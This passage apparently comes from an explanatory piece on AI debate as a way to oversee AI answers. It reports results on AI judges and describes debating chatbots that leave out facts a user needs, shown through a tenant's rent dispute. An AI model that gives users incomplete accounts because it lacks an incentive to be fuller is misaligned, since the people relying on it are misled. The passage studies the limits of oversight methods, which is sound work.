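Weaker AIs can't yet dependably replace the human judge. When Carro and colleagues tested AI judges without first giving them false beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent.

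Finally, both debaters may leave out something the user needs. In the question-and-answer experiments, judges had two answers, one of which was right, but a user's two options might both be wrong or incomplete. Suppose one chatbot argues that the tenant owes the increase from 1 June and the other argues that she doesn't. The second wins by showing that the April letter wasn't a Form 4. Neither had a reason to add that her landlord can now send a proper Form 4 and raise the rent with two months' notice. A solicitor would probably tell her this before she spent the money.
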